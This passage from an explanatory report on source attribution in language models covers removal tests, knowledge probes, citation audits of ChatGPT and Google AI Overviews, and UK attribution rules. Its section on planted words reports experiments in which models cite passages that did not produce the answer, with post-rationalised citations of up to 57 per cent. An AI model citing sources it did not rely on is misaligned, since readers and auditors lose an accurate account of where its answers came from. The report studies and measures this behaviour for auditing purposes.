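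Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify which passages came from the fine-tuning texts, treating a low score as a sign that the model had already learned the content. The best result was 52 per cent correct, against 50 for guessing. This shows that the scores can't identify those passages, but it is weaker evidence that the methods measure influence incorrectly, because the labels only record which collection a passage came from. If the fine-tuned model can answer the question on its own, it may need none of the six passages, including the three it was not trained on, and a removal method would then be right to give them all low scores.

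The simplest check for stored knowledge is to ask the question with no context, but when the model chooses from a list, a correct answer doesn't prove that it had stored the fact. Brom and Weigang gave Laya an empty request and five options. After ordinary fine-tuning, without the planted tokens, Laya picked the right intent 42 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent before. It had apparently learned which intents were common.

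### Probes for stored knowledge

Deleting the context shows whether the model could have answered without it, but not where the answer came from when the context was there. Researchers try to identify the source with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal vectors from cases where the source is known. Earlier probes were mostly trained on cases where the context contradicts what the model learned in training, so they may detect how the model resolves a contradiction rather than which source it uses.

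Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by leaving only one source available. They took names from Wikipedia passages and asked a model for each name in three ways, without showing it the passage. They deleted the name from the passage if the model could supply it, so that the model had to recall it, and otherwise left it in, so that the model had to read it. The model then completed a sentence such as "The [description] is called ...". They did this with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, using about 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each.

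A linear probe that combined vectors from all layers distinguished the two cases with an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92 at the first generated token, and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name. Part of this performance came from the wording of the passages, because classifiers given only the text reached about 0.65 to 0.68. But the probe was also right in 92 to 99.6 per cent of cases on two new sets of questions, one with passages and one without. On questions where the context contradicted stored knowledge, its F1 scores were 0.77 to 0.81, against 0.64 to 0.76 for a 2024 probe trained on such conflicts.

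In a further test, the model knew the answer and the passage was irrelevant. The probe classed 92 per cent of these answers as recalled, so it doesn't simply detect that a passage is present. In another test, an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer's exact words, and the probe's accuracy dropped to 72 per cent. The probe therefore seems to respond partly to matching words, although the model may sometimes have copied the answer from the passage.

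The third test is the most relevant to attribution. When the answer was available from both the model's training and the passage, the probe classed 87.1 per cent of answers as coming from the context. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models tend to use the context when either source would do. This is plausible, but the true source in these cases is unknown. The probe was trained only on answers with one possible source, and an answer with two might produce a mixture that its training didn't cover. The probe also treats the context as a single source, so it can't identify which of two documents an answer came from.

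The probe also does not test whether an answer is right, since many answers from the right source were still wrong. Using the wrong source did make errors more likely, though, by up to about 70 per cent when the model followed an irrelevant passage instead of its memory and by about 30 per cent when it relied on memory instead of a relevant passage.

### Two readings of a near-zero score

When an attribution method gives a near-zero score to a passage that clearly states the answer, the score may be correct because the passage made no difference, or the method may have missed a source that the model used. Deleting more of the context can settle some of these cases.

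| Situation | Delete the passage | Delete all copies | Add the passage to an empty context |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is the only source | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer appears |
| It has a copy in the context | No change | Answer changes | Answer appears |
| The model already knows the fact | No change | No change | No change |
| It is irrelevant | No change | No change | No change |

Once the auditor has found the copies, they can easily distinguish a duplicated passage from an irrelevant one. But a passage that repeats information the model learned in training gives the same results as an irrelevant passage in every column, and no deletion from the context can separate the two. A person can tell them apart by reading them, because only the first supports the answer.

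If "use" means that the answer needed the passage, the near-zero score is right in all three lower rows. Yuan and colleagues accept this for single regions, but they consider it a mistake to conclude from such a score that the answer doesn't depend on the document or that a citation of the passage is wrong.

Trinh and colleagues hold instead that a passage which contributes to an answer still contributes after the model has learned the same fact, so a faithful method should give it the same score. This seems mistaken as a requirement on removal methods. After learning the fact, the model depends less on the passage, so a score for necessity ought to fall. A score that had to stay the same regardless of what the model has learned would depend only on the passage and the answer, so it would measure support rather than necessity.

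Their objection is stronger if "use" means that the model took the information from the passage during the original run. A model can copy a sentence that it could also have recalled, and the probe results suggest that this may be common. The removal score can then be near zero even though the passage contributed to the output. Evidence of that contribution has to come from inside the model, for example from a probe or a retrieval head that copies the words.

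The choice matters when someone acts on the scores automatically. SelfCite's reward depends on how much the cited sentences change the answer's probability. If the model already knows a fact, the best supporting sentence earns almost no reward, so training does little to encourage the model to cite the sentence a reader would need to check the answer. A company deciding whether to delete a page can rely on the near-zero score if it keeps the other copies. It should repeat the test when it changes models, though, because the new model may not have learned the fact.

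## Citations and audits of deployed systems

Most of the tests described so far need the full context, and many also need the model's weights. An auditor of a commercial product usually has neither. The auditor sees an answer with citations and has to judge whether the cited pages influenced the answer or only agree with it.

### What an outside auditor can see

In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saved the data that the ChatGPT website sends to the user's browser, which shows part of what ChatGPT does between receiving a question and showing an answer. They put 80 questions to GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, 20 times each, and ran fewer tests on two other versions.

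Neither GPT-5.5 nor GPT-5.4 Thinking searched for the user's exact words in the runs where the queries were visible. In more than two thirds of the runs with Chinese questions, both versions searched only in English. GPT-5.5 typically got about 23 main search results per run and cited 6.5 pages, including some grouped under another page's link. GPT-5.4 Thinking sent about 12 queries per run, got 74 results and cited 8 pages. The models may therefore have received text from many pages they did not cite.

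Asking the same question again does not recreate the original context. Of all the pages that GPT-5.5 retrieved for a question over 20 runs, 44.5 per cent appeared in only one run and 7.7 per cent in at least 14. ChatGPT also switched models without notice in two sessions, after 14 runs in one and 16 in the other, so an auditor who repeats a question has to check each time which model answered it.

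### How a deployed citation is produced

In November 2026, Google described how it chooses the links in its AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with ordinary search results. The description comes from Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which Schwartz (2026), in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews & AI Mode*, quotes at length. There are four steps:

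1. The search engine finds pages for the query, and the system gives the model snippets from them.
2. The model may run further searches on parts of the question.
3. The model writes a response based on the results, then cites and links to pages that "support the information in the response".
4. Google's systems decide which of the supporting links to show and how, balancing relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

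Google thus claims that the search results as a group influenced the response, because the model wrote from them, but it claims only that each individual link provides support. Google calls the third step "corroboration", which is close to "corroborative", Worledge and colleagues' term for attribution by support. In an earlier document, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search*, Google similarly promises links to content that "supports the information presented".

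The first and last steps limit what a reader can infer from a link. The model receives snippets rather than whole pages, so a linked page may support the answer in a paragraph the model never received. Layout affects which links appear, so a missing link doesn't show that a page had no influence.

Wallat and colleagues point out that some systems write the answer first and find the citations with a separate search, so those citations can't reflect how the model reached the answer. In other systems, the model writes the citations as part of the answer, and these may be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be. Google doesn't specify in its description which design it uses.

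*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) repeatedly put 651 questions to a small GPT-5.4 model through OpenAI's API, which also returns the model's search results. All 22,315 pages that the model cited were among those results, so it had not invented any of the links. But the search results can't show whether a cited page supports or influenced the statement it is cited for.

### Citations that follow planted words

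Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57 per cent of citations in their experiments were post-rationalised, meaning that the model added them to an answer it had already formed. Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with an added control. In the test, a model answers a question from five passages and ends each sentence with one citation. The experimenters then copy four consecutive words from one of these sentences into a passage that the model did not cite for that sentence, and ask the question again. The originally cited passage stays in the context. If the citation moves to the altered passage, the model is probably choosing citations by matching words.

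In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

The citation moved for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 per cent of sentences on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 per cent on a set based on other web pages. Across the three Wikipedia sets, it moved for 145 of 1,123 sentences, which is closer to one in eight than the "one in seven" quoted earlier. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers had similar rates. The experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points.

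The control is to run the test without the planted words. In the main version of the test, this restores the original context, in which the model did not cite the passage for that sentence, so the control rate is essentially zero. In another version, Khan and Bhuyan planted words in passages that the answer already cited for a different sentence. The answers cited these passages in 100 per cent of cases without the planted words and in 79 to 90 per cent with them, so planting did not raise the rate. Wallat and colleagues reported raw rates without such a control. They also counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, but Khan and Bhuyan found that the words appear in 60 to 74 per cent of answers even without planting. The 57 per cent is therefore hard to compare with the newer figures.

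Even the controlled rates measure how often a citation moves after somebody alters the context, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. In an unaltered context, the passage with the best matching words will often be the one the model used. The test also doesn't measure influence directly, because Khan and Bhuyan did not delete the article on Ledger to see whether the answer changed. Their result does show that a model can move a citation without changing its answer, so a citation alone is weak evidence of where the answer came from.

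### Field audits of products and their APIs

Auditors with thousands of questions often send them through an API instead of typing them into the product, but the two can behave quite differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of answers about mental health, compared AI search products with the corresponding APIs on the same 1,140 prompts. The products gave 14.0 citations per answer and the APIs gave 9.4. GPT-5.4-mini, used through the API, searched the web for only half of its requests and answered the rest without citations. It cited 31 domains in the whole audit, while ChatGPT cited 641 in English alone. The product may run a larger model, which could explain some of this gap.

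The citations also differ when both versions search. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) sent questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, to a chat product and its API. Of the pages that either one cited, the product cited 72 per cent and the API 31 per cent. These shares add up to 103 per cent, so only about 3 per cent of the pages were cited by both. On a second test, the shares were 47 and 57 per cent, which implies an overlap of about 4 per cent.

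Jiang and colleagues tried to reconstruct ChatGPT's sources from outside by combining five pages of Google results with 20 API runs per question. They recovered 28.3 per cent of the pages that GPT-5.3 Instant cited and 26.2 per cent of those that GPT-5.5 Instant cited. When they counted websites instead of single pages, the figures were 50.3 and 48.7 per cent. Part of the shortfall must come from variation between runs, because the target included every page that ChatGPT cited in any of 20 runs.

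*What Drives AI Citations?* found more overlap between API and product citations than Jiang and colleagues did. Of the pages cited in its API runs, 59 per cent had also been cited in the last 14 days of answers collected from the product, and the product repeated its own citations at about the same rate (65 per cent). Jiang and colleagues found that only 16 to 23 per cent of the pages cited through the API were also cited by ChatGPT. The two studies used different questions, models and time windows, and it isn't clear which of these differences matters most. An auditor who relies on an API should measure the overlap on a sample of the audit's own questions.

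Most of these figures concern which pages a system cites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) separates the quality of the sources from the fidelity of the claims, which is sensible because a reputable page may not contain the claim attached to it. Outsiders can check both by reading the pages. To test whether a page influenced the answer, they would have to control what goes into the context, which AI search products don't normally allow.

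### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

An auditor who can't inspect a closed model can give the same text to an open model and study that instead. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. In the main experiment, the models answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The researchers deleted one sentence or word at a time and recorded the change in the log-odds of the answer. They compared these changes between models using the squared correlation, which is 1 when two models' changes have a perfect linear relationship and 0 when they have none.

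The table gives the median over pairs of models. The first two rows cover all eleven models. The other rows cover only five open models because they require access to the model's internals.

| Quantity compared between models | Deleting sentences | Deleting words |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Removal effects | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Attention, averaged | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Attention, maximum | 0.86 | 0.60 |
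| Attention rollout | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.84 | 0.54 |
| Alignment of that change with the answer | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The agreement of 0.45 for sentences is real but modest, since shuffling the effects gave 0.175 and repeated sampling gave a ceiling of at least 0.913. The agreement of 0.17 for words is about what shuffling gave for sentences. Agreement between attention maps fell much less from sentences to words, except for the version that takes the maximum.

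The 0.45 also includes pairs in which both models are open or both are closed. When an open model stood in for a closed one, the median was 0.40 and the best pair reached 0.56. Even this may be optimistic, since three of the six "closed" models were Llama models, whose weights are public but which the researchers ran through an API because of their size.

The last two rows of the table help explain how models with similar attention maps can have different removal effects. A sentence's effect on the log-odds of "yes" is the length of the change it makes to the model's final vector, multiplied by a constant and by the cosine of the angle between that change and the direction that separates "yes" from "no". Suppose the constant is 1 and a sentence changes the final vector by a length of 10 in two models. If the cosine is 0.2 in one model and −0.1 in the other, the sentence adds 2 to the log-odds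 in the first and subtracts 1 in the second. The two models could still have identical attention maps, because attention weights can't be negative and contain no information about this angle.

The shared patterns in attention may also have little to do with the question. All the models read the same text, with the same long sentences, punctuation and opening instructions, and these features attract attention whatever the answer is. Averaged attention and rollout each agree well from one model to the next, but have almost no correlation with each other (0.054 at most). They can't both be good guides to influence, so agreement between models doesn't show that a method is a good guide. Neither was a good guide in this experiment. Averaged attention in one model explained a median of only 0.2 per cent of the variation in how removing sentences affected another model, and rollout explained 0.3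 per cent.

These results don't contradict those for AT2, because Chlenski and colleagues tested fixed ways of combining all the heads, whereas AT2 learns from deletions which heads to rely on. They also compared effects across models and included the instructions as well as the passage.

A stand-in model can still suggest which sentences influenced an answer. In the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen2.5-14B identified the passage sentence with the most influence on GPT-4o 82 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for random choice and 63 per cent for counting shared words. On the other prompts, Qwen succeeded 47 per cent of the time. Qwen's confidence in the answer did not predict on which prompts it would identify the right sentence.

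If the closed model's API accepts documents and returns log-probabilities, the auditor can measure the effect of removing an item on the model itself, without a stand-in. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their APIs return no log-probabilities. Without log-probabilities, the auditor has to generate many answers and count how often they change. Reliably detecting that a deletion lowers an answer's frequency from 80 to 60 per cent takes about 80 runs with the item and 80 without it.

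### Attention scores in clinical summaries

A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can record the model's attention weights. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses attention weights to audit summaries of chest X-ray reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. Its method, ClinTrace, averages the attention from each generated token over all heads and layers, adds it up for each source sentence, and takes the sentence with the largest total as the token's source. ClinTrace then attributes a summary sentence to every source sentence that was chosen for enough of its tokens, and uses the sizes of the totals to give the summary sentence a groundedness score.

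Claude Opus 4.6 judged which source sentences supported each summary sentence. Measured against these judgments, ClinTrace scored 88 to 97 out of 100 on text, while random attribution scored about 30. Averaged attention was therefore good at finding supporting text in these short documents.

The researchers next asked whether correct attributions went with trustworthy summaries. They called a summary sentence faithful if Claude judged that the source fully supported it, whether or not the source had influenced the model's output. For HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model trained further on medical data, 63 per cent of the 2,477 correctly attributed sentences were faithful, compared with 42 per cent of the other 523. For Qwen3-8B, a general model, the figures were 58 and 42 per cent. Some of this difference may arise because Claude supplied both labels. If Claude found no source for a sentence, any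 attribution for that sentence would presumably count as wrong.

A difference of 21 percentage points is useful on average but is weak evidence about any one sentence. More than a third of HuatuoGPT's correctly attributed sentences were unfaithful. Because correctly attributed sentences were much more common than wrongly attributed ones, they accounted for about three quarters of all unfaithful sentences. A doctor who checked only the sentences with wrong attributions would miss most of the unfaithful ones.

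The groundedness score is more practical because it needs no judge. Withholding the 20 per cent of HuatuoGPT's sentences with the lowest scores raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7 to 72.6 per cent. These figures imply that about 82 per cent of the withheld sentences were unfaithful, so the score is a good way to choose which sentences a doctor should check first. But 57 per cent of all the unfaithful sentences were not withheld. With Qwen3-8B, withholding sentences raised the faithful share by only two or three percentage points.

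The score did not need to come from attention, either. Yan and colleagues calculated how often attention and a simpler method, text similarity, each scored a faithful sentence higher than an unfaithful one. For HuatuoGPT, attention did so 77 per cent of the time and text similarity 76 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 59 and 70 per cent. Text similarity also works with closed models, because it needs only the source and the summary.

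Yan and colleagues themselves describe attention-based attribution as correlational, not causal. Suppose a summary says that a patient reported chest pain, and the patient denies it. A high groundedness score wouldn't show whether the model took the claim from a particular line of the conversation. The hospital has the conversation and the model, so it can test this by deleting the line and generating the summary again.

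### What UK law requires of Google

In June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, imposed a legal requirement on how Google attributes publishers' content in AI search features shown to people in the UK. Under paragraph 8 of the CMA's *Publisher CR Notice* (CR stands for "conduct requirement"), Google must take reasonable steps to attribute this content "clearly, accurately" and must give users a clear way to reach it. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's summary for publishers, *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026).

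An earlier draft of the accompanying notes referred to content that makes a "significant contribution" to a response. Google objected that this is inherently hard to determine, and that it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA dropped the phrase in its *Publisher CR final decision*, accepting that it was ambiguous and that identifying such sources is technically difficult. This assessment seems fair, given how much the measures of contribution disagree.

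Google must therefore attribute individual pages, but the requirement includes no test of whether those pages influenced the response. The final decision says that users should be able to understand "what sources informed an AI generated response", and "informed" suggests influence. But the notice doesn't define "accurately", so Google could probably argue that a link is accurate if the page supports the sentence beside it, whether or not the model relied on that page. Google may also take user experience, design and the diversity of sources into account, which fits its practice of choosing among the supporting links.

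Google must also publish explanations. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, these should cover how it identifies the content to attribute, how it monitors the accuracy of its attributions, and how publishers can identify wrong ones. Google's November documentation covers these topics. Google may leave out information that would significantly harm its business, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why. The CMA decided against a special complaints procedure and an initial independent audit. It will rely mainly on reports from Google, every six months in the first year and normally once a year after that, though it can commission outside reports if it has concerns.

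Another part of the requirement may be more useful for testing influence. By March 2027, Google must let publishers withdraw single pages from use in its AI search responses. A publisher could then compare the answers before and after withdrawing a page. This would be a crude removal test, because the search engine may replace the page with another that contains the same fact, and answers vary from run to run even when no page is withdrawn.

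### What a checkable claim has to state

Someone else can check an attribution claim only if it contains enough detail to repeat the test. The evidence suggests five things to state:

1. The unit. The claim should name the item (a page, a snippet, a sentence or a word) and the part of the answer it is supposed to explain, along with the model version and the date. A result for sentences may not hold for words, as the fall from 0.45 to 0.17 between models shows.
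2. The sense of "use". The claim should say whether it means attention, contribution, necessity, sufficiency or support. A link in an AI Overview is a claim of support.
3. The comparison input. A claim of influence has to say what the auditor changed, for example whether a sentence was deleted or replaced, and whether the model wrote a new answer or only scored the old one. It also needs a control run without the change, like the one that Khan and Bhuyan added.
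4. The treatment of duplicates. The auditor should say how the search for other copies worked, whether the test removed them together or separately, and whether the model could answer with no documents at all.
5. The uncertainty. For a removal test, this means the number of runs and a range for the result. For a score based on attention, it means the error rate on similar cases where the truth is known.

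For the Tuesday example, such a claim might read: "We generated 20 answers from the full context, and all of them were Tuesday. Without copy A, one answer in 20 changed (95 per cent interval: 1 to 24 per cent). Without both copies, 18 in 20 changed (70 to 97 per cent). We read the whole context and found no third copy. With no documents, the model never answered Tuesday." This shows that the answer usually depended on having one of the two copies, without claiming which copy the model read.

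An auditor of an AI search product can seldom test whether a cited page influenced an answer, but can still make a smaller claim that others can check. For example, the auditor might report that the linked page supports the second sentence of the answer, and that the product cited the page in 14 of 20 runs on 1 December. A reader can open the page to confirm the support, and another auditor can repeat the runs, but neither check shows whether the page influenced the answer.
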